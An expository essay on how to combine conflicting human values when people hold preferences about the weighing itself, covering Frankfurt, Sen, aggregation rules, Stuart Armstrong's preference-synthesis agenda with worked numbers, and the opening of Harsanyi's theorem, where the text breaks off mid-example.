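# Combining human values when people have preferences about how those values are weighed

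## First-order preferences, second-order preferences and ways of combining them

People's values often conflict. One person may want both a demanding career and a close family life, and the residents of a town may disagree about whether an empty field should become a park or a clinic. Anyone who acts on behalf of such people has to decide how much each value counts. Economists and philosophers have long studied that decision, and designers of AI systems that learn what people want and act on it now face it in practice. People often have preferences about how the values are weighed, which complicates the decision.

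Suppose Ruth is a novelist whose father is ill. She has been offered a six-month residency abroad, where she could finish her book but would not see him. When she has had to choose between the book and her father before, she has usually chosen the book, but she thinks he should count for more than he has in those choices. A software assistant that runs her affairs could weigh the two as she has in the past and accept the residency, or weigh them as she thinks she should and decline it. Her brother Tom faces a similar conflict and has no view about how to settle it. Should a system that learns people's values follow a view like Ruth's, and what should it do for Tom?

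### Utilities, weights and value learning

Here, a value is something a person cares about for its own sake, such as Ruth's book or time with her father. A preference is a ranking of one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* distinguishes partial preferences, which rank options in one respect, from total preferences, which rank them all things considered. Ruth ranks her two options one way in terms of her book and the opposite way in terms of time with her father. She lacks a way to combine these partial rankings into a total one.

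A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Decision theorists use gambles to measure how much she prefers one outcome to another. Suppose Ruth, thinking only of the book, finds staying at home exactly as good as a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the residency and a 70 per cent chance of abandoning the book for good. If abandoning the book has utility 0 and the residency has utility 1, then staying at home has utility 0.3. Suppose also that, thinking only of her father, she assigns staying at home utility 1 and the residency utility 0.

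The endpoints 0 and 1 are arbitrary, as are the zero and the unit of any such function. The same is true of temperature scales, where the gap between 41 and 43 degrees Celsius equals the gap between 27 and 29, and the two gaps remain equal after conversion to Fahrenheit. Differences in utility on one scale can likewise be compared with each other, but a utility of 2 does not mean that an option is twice as good as one with a utility of 1.

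A weight is the number by which a value is multiplied before it is combined with others. With equal weights of 1, staying scores 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 and the residency scores 0 + 1 = 1, so Ruth should stay. With a weight of 2 on the book, staying scores 1.6 and the residency 2, so she should go. The residency scores higher once the book weighs more than about 1.43 times as much as her father. Since the unit of each function is arbitrary, a weight has no meaning until somebody fixes the units. Doubling every number in the book function has the same effect as doubling its weight. The usual remedy is normalisation, which means rescaling utility functions to a common unit so that they can be added.

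Adding up weighted utilities is an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several utility functions or rankings into one ranking or choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists following the majority of the rankings, treating every conflict as a tie, and weighing by intuition. Most people weigh by intuition in practice, but it offers no good safeguard against inconsistency.

The weights may not exist before the decision. Robert Nozick, whom the encyclopedia quotes, held that "reasons do not come with previously assigned weights" and that deciding is partly a matter of assigning them. Some psychologists go further and hold that people construct their total preferences when somebody asks for them, so the framing of the question affects the answer. If that is right, Tom may not yet have any weights for even a clever observer to discover.

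This matters for value learning, the practice of inferring what people value from their behaviour, statements or other evidence, so that an AI system can act on it. Much of the field starts from choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model, Boltzmann rationality, under which a person usually but not always takes the better option. The probability of a choice *c* rises with its expected utility:

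P(*c*) ∝ exp(β · E[U(*c*)])

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks what she prefers. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, her probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. With two options, the log odds of choosing the first over the second equal β times the first option's utility minus the second's.

If Ruth has chosen the book in 88 per cent of comparable conflicts, the log-odds are about 2. A utility gap of 0.4 with β = 5 fits that record, and so does a gap of 2 with β = 1, so we can't tell from the record alone whether she cares a little more about the book and chooses carefully or cares much more and chooses carelessly. The problem is not limited to this model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that even an observer who favours simple explanations can't rule out absurd hypotheses,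 such as that a person consistently acts against her own preferences. It is even harder to infer from Ruth's choices that she thinks their balance is wrong. The system would probably have to ask her or overhear her criticising her own choices.

### Preferences about preferences

Ruth's wishes to finish the book and to be with her father are first-order preferences, which are about the world or one's own life. Her view that her father should count for more is a meta-preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have or how they should count. Philosophers often call this a "second-order preference", though preferences can also be third-order or higher.

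Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its best-known form in a 1971 paper on free will. He argued that many animals have desires, but only human beings seem able to want to have certain desires. He compared two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may also have conflicting desires but has no preference about which one he acts on. Ruth mildly resembles the unwilling addict, and Tom is a wanton on this one question.

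The economist Amartya Sen proposed a similar structure in response to a problem he saw in economics. In a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, he wrote that economists expect a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, and describe both what he thinks should be done and what he actually does. Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes two ways people depart from self-interest. Sympathy means that another person's suffering makes one's own life worse, while commitment means acting because one thinks it right, even if one ends up worse off. To account for commitment, Sen proposed replacing the single ranking with a structure that includes meta-rankings, or rankings of rankings.

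Three options allow six strict rankings from best to worst, and a meta-ranking puts those six in order. Someone can therefore act on one ranking while placing another above it as the one a better person would have. Sen had already written about the relation between choice and morality in *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974). He applied meta-rankings to the prisoners' dilemma, in which each of two people does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but if neither cooperates, both end up worse off than if both had. A person in this situation can see that they would both do better with different preferences, and can rank those preferences above the ones they have.

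Sen's device can express finer views than Frankfurt's. Each choice of weights for Ruth's two values produces a ranking of her options, so with enough options a ranking of rankings can favour a modest shift towards her father over giving up the book entirely. Neither device includes a measure of how strongly she holds that view.

### Wanting a desire, wanting it to count, and wanting a rule

The phrase "second-order preference" covers at least three different wishes, and a system that confused them would make real mistakes.

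One kind of second-order preference is the wish to have a desire, or to be rid of one. Frankfurt's example, which *Frankfurt's Theory* retells, is a psychologist who treats drug addicts and wants to crave a drug so that she knows what it is like, but does not want to take the drug. A system would be badly wrong to read her wish as an instruction to give drug-taking more weight. Someone can also wish not to act on a desire without wishing to lose it. Greenspan points out that a smoker who wants to quit wants the desire to smoke not to move her, but may or may not want the desire to vanish, since she might be happy to go on liking the smell.

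Even if someone succeeds in acquiring a desire, that may not settle how much it should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates a case from Elijah Millgram about a car salesman who makes himself like the useless accessories he has to sell. When he loses the job and the dealer offers him a car with all of them fitted, he remembers how he came to like them and ignores the desire. Millgram concludes that the desire was never genuine. It could also have been genuine but given no weight by the salesman, in which case his example belongs with the next kind of wish.

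That is the wish for a desire to count for more, or for less, when desires conflict. Ruth already loves her father, but she objects to how seldom that love decides what she does. Frankfurt's closest concept is the second-order volition, a wish that a certain desire be the one that moves a person to act. But a volition in his sense only selects which desire prevails, not how much each one counts. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) comes closer, saying that people have preferences over which of their conflicting preferences should win out, "and at what cost". A weight expresses that cost. Ruth may think her father should come before six months of writing but not before her whole career. Endorsement is the degree to which a person, through one preference, approves or disapproves of another in this way, and so raises or lowers the other's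 weight.

A person can also have a wish about the rule for combining values rather than about the individual values. Ruth might have no opinion on whether her book or her father matters more, yet insist that neither should ever be sacrificed entirely. Suppose a shorter residency becomes available, worth 0.8 to the book and 0.35 to her father. If she adds the scores with equal weights, the residency gets 1.15 and staying gets 1.3, so she stays. If she instead chooses the option with the higher minimum score, she takes the shorter residency, because its lower score is 0.35 and the lower score for staying is 0.3. A wish about weights and a wish about rules can lead to the same choice in one decision and different choices in the next. Both are meta-preferences about weighing, that is, preferences about how much each value should count or what rule should combine them.

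Wishes about the rules for combining preferences are familiar from politics. In *Consistency between tastes and values*, Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (2000) call these wishes aggregation-values. They distinguish them from tastes, which are self-interested, and from end-values, which restrict the results a person finds morally acceptable. In their example, Bob is a member of parliament who campaigns against illegal immigration but employs an illegal immigrant as a babysitter. To test his consistency, they imagine that everyone has Bob's tastes, combine those tastes by a rule Bob accepts, and check whether he could accept the outcome. He could not, but the test does not show whether he should dismiss the babysitter or drop the campaign.

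The same test also constrains people whose preferences are less awkward than Bob's. Someone who wants society to maximise the sum of utilities, and who also objects to income inequality, passes only if her own utility from income is concave, meaning that each extra pound adds no more than the one before. A person's other beliefs and wants can therefore limit which rules she can prefer and still pass the test.

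None of this shows that meta-preferences should take priority. Philosophers disagree about whether they express the real person better than the desires they criticise. Frankfurt tried in many articles to say which mental states are a person's own in the relevant sense, and Scanlon remarks that the answer has proved elusive. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, starts from the common judgement that a heroin addict's craving is not part of her true self when she wishes she did not have it. He then reverses the case and denies that the order of the desires is what counts. If he is right, Ruth's view needs a better claim to authority than being second-order. Franklin and colleagues think that any account of acting in someone's best interests must take meta-preferences into account, but that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order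 preference.

### Three rules and ten people

So far the conflict has been inside one person. In the next example, ten people must choose one of three options, A, B or C. Nine of them value the options at 1, 0 and 0.8 respectively, and the tenth values them at 0, 1 and 0.7. Each person's scale runs from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best.

Three aggregation rules are enough to show how much the choice of rule matters. The sum adds the ten utilities and takes the option with the highest total. The Nash product multiplies them and takes the option with the highest product. Max-min takes the option whose worst-off person has the highest utility.

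| Option | Each of nine people | Tenth person | Sum | Nash product | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.9 | about 0.094 | 0.7 |

The sum selects A, because moving from A to C would take 0.2 from each of the nine, 1.8 in total, and give the tenth person only 0.7. The Nash product selects C, because a single zero makes the whole product zero, however well everyone else does. Max-min also selects C, and would still do so with nine thousand people in place of the nine. A simple majority vote selects A.

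These verdicts depend on the scales. Tripling the tenth person's numbers doesn't change her preferences, but C now beats A under the sum, by 9.3 to 9. Tripling doesn't affect the ranking under the Nash product, because it triples every product, but shifting the zero can. Adding 0.2 to all of her numbers also leaves her preferences unchanged, but A now beats C under the product, by 0.2 to about 0.12. This shift doesn't affect the ranking under the sum, because it raises every total by the same amount. Either change can affect the ranking under max-min. Whoever sets the zero and the unit therefore does part of the weighing before any rule applies.

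The same arithmetic would work for one person with ten values, who can also face the kind of problem that economists first proved for electorates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem by Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause about rules that use only the order of the options on each value and ignore how large the differences are. No such rule can meet four plausible conditions and also always produce a complete and consistent overall ranking.

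The two cases differ morally, though. If Ruth gives up the residency, she loses the writing time but gains the months with her father, and the view about how to balance them is her own. If the ten people take option A, the tenth gets her worst outcome and nothing in return. Her attachment to B is a minority value, one held by a small share of a population, and a rule that follows totals or majorities can leave it with no effect on the outcome. The nine might also have opinions about how much she should count. Those would be external preferences, which are preferences about other people's lives or about how much their values should count. A reason to let Ruth weigh her own two values doesn't by itself justify letting nine people weigh a tenth person's.

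### Four positions

Four views compete over who or what should settle the weighing:

- A person's own strong meta-preferences about weighing should govern how her values combine, and a default rule should apply only where she has none.
- One fixed rule should combine everyone's values, whatever any of them thinks of the rule.
- The weights should come from a person's idealised preferences, the ones she would have under better conditions such as full information and long reflection.
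- The group whose values are at stake should choose the rule, much as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by an AI system to negotiate the standards it follows.

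## Following a person's own preferences about weighing, with a default where there are none

The most detailed version of the first position comes from Stuart Armstrong, the AI safety researcher who showed with Mindermann how little behaviour alone reveals about preferences. He wanted a procedure that turns one person's inconsistent values into a single utility function for an AI system to act on. He set out his approach in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), revised it in several short posts and then a research agenda, and discussed the agenda in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019).

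Armstrong thought earlier attempts were too elegant. Hedonic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and pain, can rank any two outcomes but ignores most of what people care about. Philosophers have written at length about the trolley problem, in which a bystander can sacrifice one person to save several, but it involves only a tiny part of anyone's values. Armstrong settled for an adequate result. To be adequate, a result must not lead to disaster by the person's own current values. Any strong value or meta-preference she has must also strongly influence the result, unless her other values weigh strongly against it.

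Armstrong would give Ruth's meta-preferences this influence because he doesn't think there is a correct combination of a person's values to discover. Different assumptions about what counts as a preference, and about how preferences combine, lead to different utility functions. He sees no principled way to choose among them except the person's own meta-preferences, incomplete and contradictory as those are. A designer who ignores Ruth's view that her father should count for more has to use some other view, probably the designer's own. The argument depends on Armstrong's scepticism about moral truth, which Wei Dai, who writes on philosophy and AI safety, thinks is too uncertain to build into a plan.

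### Partial preferences

The procedure starts from what Armstrong calls partial preferences, a term he uses more narrowly than the Stanford Encyclopedia does. In his sense, a partial preference is a person's mental comparison of two situations that differ in only one respect. Examples are wishing to be rich rather than poor and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugger. Each partial preference has a weight that reflects how intensely the person holds it.

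Because these comparisons are in the person's head rather than in her behaviour, they offer a way around Armstrong's result with Mindermann. Armstrong admits that he is assuming the comparisons should be treated as the person's preferences, and that someone else could accept all the facts about her brain and not do the same.

At any moment a person has only a few such comparisons in mind, so the system has to ask about the rest or predict what she would answer. This is risky because a question can create the preference it asks about. Armstrong gives the example of someone who has never thought about liposuction. She will be against it if the description she hears begins by saying that lazy people can cheat this way, but she won't mind it if the description begins by saying that efficient people can optimise this way.

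In 2018 he first proposed averaging the weights she would come to give the value across possible futures in which she had thought about the matter without undue influence from the AI. He said that defining those futures was vital and that he had not yet done so. In 2019 he replaced them with "one-step hypotheticals", questions that take a person only a little way from her present situation and need no long description. A system could ask Ruth whether she would take the residency if her father were well, but it could not give her a two-hour lecture on the duties of daughters and then ask her again. The change keeps the procedure close to the person as she is now, and further from the idealised preferences of the third position.

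Armstrong also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what we would owe to plants if they were conscious, because the person's concepts may not apply there. He tries to filter out factual mistakes too. If a man wants to date someone because he thinks it will make him happy and respected, the procedure counts his wishes for happiness and respect. If he is wrong about what the relationship would bring, the AI should steer him away from it.

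### The default

Suppose the system now has a long list of weighted comparisons. Armstrong's default has three steps.

First, it groups similar comparisons and extends each group to situations the person has never considered. Her fear of that alley, for instance, might become a general aversion to violence and theft. Each group then has a utility function that scores every outcome, but only in one respect.

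Next, the method normalises these functions. In one worked example, Armstrong assigns 1 to what the person would achieve by pursuing a value as well as she could, and 0 to what she would achieve by working against it as hard as she could. Finally, the method multiplies each function by its weight and adds the results.

Armstrong expects that adding values together will produce compromises, because two values are rarely exact opposites. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

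Armstrong accepts that the normalising step is weak. It depends on what a person can achieve, so two people who care about the same things to the same degree could get different weights because one is more capable. The weights can also depend on when the system does the calculation, since a person's opportunities change. He defended the step by saying he knew of nothing better. A reader raised another problem, with the sum. Suppose a person has a thousand weak preferences, each meant to reach at most 1, and an error in the definition of one lets it reach a million if the world fills up with paperclips. The sum will then favour paperclips. Armstrong agreed, and said that a rule closer to taking the minimum would be safer.

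He later found a more basic fault in adding. In *Toy model piece 5: combining partial preferences* (2019), he considers someone who prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D and B to E, all with weight 1. If each comparison adds half a point to the better option and takes half a point from the worse one, A and B both score 1. They tie even though she directly prefers A to B, only because B appears in more comparisons. If she also preferred B to some sixth option, B would score higher than A.

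His replacement treats each comparison as a claim about the size of a gap. A preference for A over B with weight 1 says that A's utility should be 1 higher than B's. Usually no set of utilities can match every claim, so the system looks for the set that comes closest, by minimising

Σ *w* · (*w* − gap)²

where *w* is the weight of a comparison and the gap is the difference in utility between its two options. The weight appears twice because a strong preference both claims a large gap and matters more when claims conflict. If B is fixed at 0, the best fit puts A at 2/3, C at −2/3, and D and E at −1. A is now above B, as it should be. The gap between A and C is 4/3, a compromise between the gap of 1 that the direct comparison claims and the gap of 2 that results from going through B.

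This default would handle all of Tom's conflict, since he has no view about how to settle it. For other people, Armstrong means it as a starting point and expects their meta-preferences to change much of it. He compares it to giving a racing car four wheels, a cockpit and an engine before an AI finishes the design.

### Changing the weights

The simplest meta-preferences endorse or reject other preferences. In the 2018 version, the AI gives each endorsement a number between −1 and 1. The value's effective weight is then

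effective weight = max(0, own weight + Σ (weight of meta-preference × its endorsement of the value))

The sum includes every meta-preference that applies to the value. If other meta-preferences apply to any of these, the system adjusts the weights of the affected ones before computing the sum, and no preference can endorse itself.

The limit at zero distinguishes wanting a value to stop counting from wanting its opposite. Someone who says she isn't worried about her weight wants slimness to stop counting, but that doesn't mean she wants to be fat. Her attitude can cancel a preference for slimness, but however strong it is, it can't become a preference for being fat. If she did want to be fat, that would be a separate value with its own weighting.

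Armstrong's running example is a man who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. Suppose his preference for bacon has a weight of 0.8 and his preference for slimness 0.5, and he also wants short-term pleasures to count for less and long-term goals for more. This meta-preference gives bacon an endorsement of −0.8 and slimness +0.4. (The numbers here and in the table are illustrative, not Armstrong's.) If the meta-preference has a weight of 0.5, the weight of bacon falls to 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and that of slimness rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

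| Weight of the meta-preference | Bacon | Slimness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The order reverses once the meta-preference weighs more than 0.25, but a weaker one can still change what he does. Suppose eating bacon whenever he likes scores 1 for bacon and 0 for slimness, never eating it scores 0 and 1, and eating it only on Sundays scores 0.4 and 0.9. With the original weights, unlimited bacon beats Sunday bacon by 0.8 to 0.77. With a meta-preference of only 0.1, Sunday bacon wins by about 0.77 to 0.72, although bacon still weighs more than slimness. It seems right that a mild wish for more restraint can lead to mild restraint.

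The table assumes that the meta-preference acts on the values and never the other way round. Armstrong adopted that ordering in 2019. Earlier, in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he had considered every order in which the preferences could act, let each one adjust only those after it, and averaged the results, in order to handle preferences that refer to each other in a circle. This averaging also halves the effect of a single meta-preference, because it comes after any given value in half of the orders. At a weight of 0.5, bacon and slimness would then tie at 0.6 each. The 2019 version is closer to his second condition, that strong meta-preferences should strongly influence the result.

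A meta-preference placed above a value doesn't necessarily override it. Armstrong says that a vague desire to live up to some formal standard need not override love for a particular person, or empathy for an enemy. He agrees with Franklin and colleagues on this.

Meta-preferences can also delete values. Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019) applies the procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot has strong preferences about which bin each object goes into and two weak preferences, with weights of 2 and 1, about objects on the conveyor belt. It also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 2, that only the preferences about bins should matter. This reduces both conveyor-belt preferences to zero, even though they had produced penalties of up to 4.44 in the robot's utility function. The meta-preference acts on how strongly the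 robot holds a preference rather than how much is at stake, so a fairly weak meta-preference can remove an even weaker value.

Another of the robot's meta-preferences has a smaller effect. The robot puts a weight of 20 on getting cubes into the right bin rather than the wrong one, and 17 on doing the same for eggs, but it thinks that the two should count equally. This meta-preference has a weight of only 1, so it moves each number by 1, to 19 and 18. A weight of 1.5 would make them equal.

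### Changing the rule

Armstrong's procedure also allows for preferences about the rule itself. For example, Ruth might want neither of her two values ever to be sacrificed entirely, and no change to their weights can express that. A person can endorse or reject whole methods of combining values, and each method produces its own utility function. The final utility function is a mixture of these, in which the default has some weight *d* and the method the person prefers is weighted by *w*, the weight of her preference for it.

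Suppose, in her earlier choice between staying at home and a shorter residency, that the sum is the default and she prefers the rule that goes by the lowest score. Each option then gets *d* times its sum plus *w* times its lowest score. If *d* is 1, staying gets 1.3 + 0.3*w* and the shorter residency gets 1.15 + 0.35*w*, so she goes only if *w* is greater than 3. If *d* were 0.5, *w* would only have to be greater than 1.5.

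So whether her preference counts as strong depends on *d*, and nothing about Ruth determines *d*. In the robot example, Armstrong notes how much depends on this number. When a meta-preference adjusts the weight of a value, he only needs to know how strong the person's preferences are relative to each other, but when it adjusts the rule, he has to compare it with the default, which isn't one of her preferences. He concedes that the point at which a meta-preference seriously changes the method is somewhat arbitrary.

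Unlike the first position as stated earlier, Armstrong's procedure has no point at which a person's own view takes over from the default. The default always has some influence, and the person's view moves the result away from it by degrees. One advantage is that a slight error in measuring how strongly Ruth feels can't switch her from one rule to another. But a mixture can't satisfy people who want a rule without exceptions. Total utilitarians, for example, think that the best world is the one with the greatest sum of welfare. Armstrong says some of them strongly prefer a system that is 100 per cent total utilitarian to one that is 99.99 per cent total utilitarian and 0.01 per cent something else. He had no solution for them in 2018.

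Meta-preferences can also conflict. Someone may want a simple moral system and also believe that human values are complex and easily lost. Armstrong resolves such conflicts with the default, even when one of the meta-preferences rejects the default. Using the person's own preferred rule would seem less high-handed, but it is hard to make work. The system would first have to find out which rule she prefers for combining meta-preferences, and her views about that could conflict too. At some level there has to be a rule she didn't choose, and Armstrong puts it at the top and works down. Charlie Steiner's *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) summarises the order of work as sorting the preferences by level, combining the highest level first, and updating the procedure before moving on to the next.

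Armstrong would let people decide more about how their values are weighed if someone found a method that always reached an answer and didn't let a preference strengthen itself through feedback. For the same reason, he accepts a meta-preference that simple preferences should get extra weight, which can be applied as the system goes along, but not one that the finished utility function should be simple, because that function doesn't exist yet. His scheme doesn't solve the problem of preferences that refer to themselves, or of the common urge to reject whatever answer a machine computes.

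In 2018 Armstrong guessed that few people have strong intuitions about how to settle disputes between methods, and that those who do are mostly trying to help some particular value. If Ruth turned out to favour whichever rule sent her abroad, for example, it would make more sense to record that she cares a lot about the book than to record a preference about rules. If Armstrong is right, the default will settle most questions at the higher levels, so the choice of default matters more than the name of the position suggests.

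### Minimums and exchange rates

The default adds values together, but in March 2019 Armstrong decided that this was wrong for some of them. He cares about reducing poverty and the risk of human extinction, and he wouldn't mind if adding these values together meant that all his effort went to one of them. He also wants to be generous and to read interesting books, but he would object if adding those together meant that he never did one of them again. He calls the first kind world preferences and the second kind, which concern the sort of person he wants to be, identity preferences.

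For identity preferences he proposed a smooth minimum, a rule that gives most of the influence to whichever value is doing worst. If *G* is the utility from generosity and *R* the utility from reading, the score is something like

(λ_G · e^(−*G*) · *G* + λ_R · e^(−*R*) · *R*) / (e^(−*G*) + e^(−*R*))

where λ_G and λ_R are the weights. Suppose both are 1. A life with no generosity and a lot of reading, with *G* = 0 and *R* = 6, has a higher sum than a life with 2.5 of each. But the smooth minimum gives the first life about 0.015 and the second 2.5.

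Taken literally, the formula can lower the score when a person reads more, even if they are just as generous. If *G* stays at 0 while *R* rises from 1 to 2, the score falls from about 0.27 to 0.24. Other smooth versions of the minimum, such as −ln(e^(−*G*) + e^(−*R*)), don't have this problem. Armstrong proposes only "something like" this formula, so one of them could replace it.

Any rule of this kind also needs a zero point for each value, because it compares the levels of the two values. Armstrong suggested basing the zero on how the person sees her current situation. A meta-preference could then shift a value's level instead of its weight. If she wants generosity to count for less, the system raises generosity's level, so that it is less often the value doing worst. He was also reluctant to let a meta-preference remove an identity preference altogether, since the identity preference might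 be a key part of who she is even if she disapproves of it.

By the end of that month he had changed his mind again. He now thought the AI should copy the rate at which the person actually exchanges one value for another, rather than have the designer choose in advance between a sum and a smooth minimum. That rate can change with how well each value is doing. A woman who reads six evenings a week and never volunteers might give up three evenings of reading for her first evening of volunteering, but once she volunteers twice a week, she might not give up even one more. A sum with fixed weights can't describe her if each evening counts the same, because it implies one rate throughout. A strict minimum can't either, because it would count extra reading as worthless whenever volunteering is behind. The system would have to learn a curve from her answers, smooth out the noise and extend the curve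 to situations she has never been in. Her meta-preferences would limit how it does this. For example, a moral principle she considers universal would constrain the result even in cases far from her experience.

This is the most attractive form of the default because it leaves the least to the designer, but Ruth's case shows a difficulty. Her past choices imply a rate of exchange between her book and her father, and she objects to that rate. Armstrong means the rate in her mind rather than in her behaviour, which helps. Still, if she thinks about the trade-off when the system asks, her answer may already include her view that her father should count for more. Applying that view again as a meta-preference would count it twice. To avoid this, the system would need to separate what she is inclined to trade from what she thinks she should trade, and a single answer may contain both.

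### An example from population ethics

Armstrong's fullest example with a human subject, from January 2019, is about population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds that contain different people or different numbers of people. He chose it because intuitions about it conflict badly. His subject hasn't thought much about it. She has a vague preference for total utilitarianism, some preference for equality, and a stock of examples of good and bad societies from history, books and films. Her only relevant meta-preference is for simple theories.

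The AI predicts how Armstrong's subject would react to three well-known ideas. The mere addition argument starts with a small, very happy population and adds people whose lives are worth living but less good, which seems to make nothing worse. It then redistributes welfare so that everyone is equal and the total is higher, which seems better. Repeating these steps leads to the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than the small happy one. The very repugnant conclusion is that this remains true even if the larger world also includes many people in terrible suffering. The subject finds the argument logical but recoils from both conclusions.

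Her taste for simplicity gives the argument some force, and Armstrong converts that force into extra weight for total utilitarianism. Only part of the simplicity weight goes there, because the argument works for someone who cares about the total and fails for an egalitarian. He divides it according to how much she favours each view. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that total welfare and equality each weigh 3, her examples weigh 4, and simplicity weighs 2. Half of the simplicity weight then goes to total welfare, which rises to 4:

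*U* = 4 × total welfare + 3 × equality + 4 × fit with her examples

Fitting her examples, Armstrong supposes, would mostly mean giving priority to people who are badly off, with some complications.

Suppose each part runs from 0 to 1. The enormous population scores 1 for total welfare, 1 for equality, because everyone there is equally badly off, and 0 for her examples, for a weighted total of 7. A smaller, flourishing and fairly equal world might score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, for a total of 8.8, so it wins. If she cared much more about simplicity and gave it a weight above 14, total welfare would weigh more than 10 and the enormous population would win. That fits Armstrong's remark that philosophers, or people with strong philosophical meta-preferences, will get neater and more extreme results than everyone else.

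The combined function generally favours worlds that do well on all three counts. It allows a little more inequality in exchange for a large gain in total welfare, but rules out worlds that maximise one and do very badly on the others. Armstrong likes that it discards no preferences. He argues that keeping a weak preference makes little practical difference, and that most of the AI catastrophes he worries about involve goals that are too simple.

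However, Armstrong made many of the choices in this example himself. He had the AI present the mere addition argument to his subject, who leaned towards total utilitarianism and equality, before bringing in her examples. If he had combined her examples with her theories first, the argument would have had no force and total welfare would have gained no weight. He chose his order because he thinks the argument sounds persuasive even to people who should, on balance, reject it. He picked these three ideas because philosophers talk about them. Some of her examples may also rest on mistakes. If she favours equality because she imagines that poor people suffer more than they do, correcting her could change how much she cares about equality, and possibly other things too. She could have meta-preferences about all of these choices, but she has never thought about them, so Armstrong's defaults apply.

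### Avoiding disaster

Armstrong's first condition is that the result must not be a disaster by the person's own standards. His main safeguard is that the procedure includes all of her preferences. If adding up those about pain, autonomy and growth produced a plan to kill everyone, her strong preference against killing everyone would push the result away from it. He also expects that a civilisation with the resources of many galaxies could settle conflicts between values with little sacrifice, because most values have diminishing returns. Once one value has received a great deal, a small amount of resources does more good for another.

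Armstrong argues that the result could contain all of a person's preferences and still be a disaster, because some judgements about the result as a whole don't fit the format of weighted preferences. For example, a person may fear a world that looks wonderful but is subtly awful, and this fear no longer serves its purpose once the system turns it into one more weighted preference. Armstrong would keep a few such judgements outside the procedure, as tests that the finished utility function has to pass.

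A real system could only approximate this, since the full version involves answers to millions of questions that nobody has asked. Armstrong argues that a rough version should still avoid the worst outcomes. He reasons that if people can see at once that total loneliness is a bad way to prevent the pain of human contact, an AI with an accurate model of them should be able to identify it as bad too. This assumes that the system's errors are ones people would notice. The paperclip example, in which a single faulty definition outweighs everything the system has learned correctly, suggests otherwise.

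A result that passes the test can still seem bad to other people. The procedure corrects factual errors, but Armstrong says explicitly that if a person is bigoted or selfish, her utility function will be too.

### Later work and the limit to one person

When Armstrong published the agenda in June 2019, he put the chance that it could lead to a safe AI at more than 10 per cent, and the chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches at 95 per cent. The robot example, published later that year, exposed some gaps in the earlier posts. When the robot considers the job in advance, it doesn't care whether it or a second robot sorts an object. Halfway through, it wants to have done at least as much as the other. The two answers lead to different utility functions, and unless the robot has a meta-preference about which to trust, the designer needs another default.

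The example also raises the problem of new kinds of object. If purple cubes appear on the belt, the robot could ignore them, treat them as imperfect red cubes, or put them in a bin of their own between the red and the blue. All three options are consistent with its existing preferences. The same problem arises for a person's values whenever the world changes, and the agenda had left it largely to standard machine learning. By 2022 Armstrong was working on it directly, calling it concept extrapolation. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview for a podcast on AI risk, he discusses what happens when an AI's model of the world improves while its goals keep their old definitions. He expects this mismatch to go badly wrong, and wants the goals to change along with the model. This would strengthen the first step of the default, where the system extends a person's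 comparisons to unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't help decide how much her meta-preferences should then count.

The agenda ends with one utility function for one person. In *Combining individual preference utility functions* (2019), Armstrong treats combining different people's functions as a separate, later step, and he considers first removing people's wishes for others to do badly.

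## Applying one fixed rule to everyone's values

Armstrong's procedure could apply one rule to Ruth's values and another to Tom's, because she has a view about how values should be weighed and he has none. A simpler proposal is to use the same rule for everyone, whatever they think of it. Anyone could then work out in advance how the rule would treat a given set of values. The system would not need to learn what people think about weighing, and nobody could gain influence by claiming a convenient view about it.

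Any fixed rule would have these advantages, even a silly one, so a defender of one particular rule needs a further reason for it. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known reason for adding utilities.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem concerns prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with very little mathematics. It has three premises:

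- Each person's ranking of prospects fits expected utility theory. Outcomes have utilities, and one prospect ranks above another exactly when its average utility, weighted by probability, is higher.
- The overall ranking, which takes everyone into account, fits expected utility theory too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex-ante Pareto principle, and "ex ante" means that it applies before anyone knows how the risks will turn out.

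It follows that the overall ranking is a weighted sum of people's utilities, with a positive weight for each person.

Suppose a host gives Ann and Bob one piece of fruit each. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so on each person's scale a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6 and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.8. On the overall scale, two bananas are worth 1 and two coconuts 0. The problem is to find *x*, the overall value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

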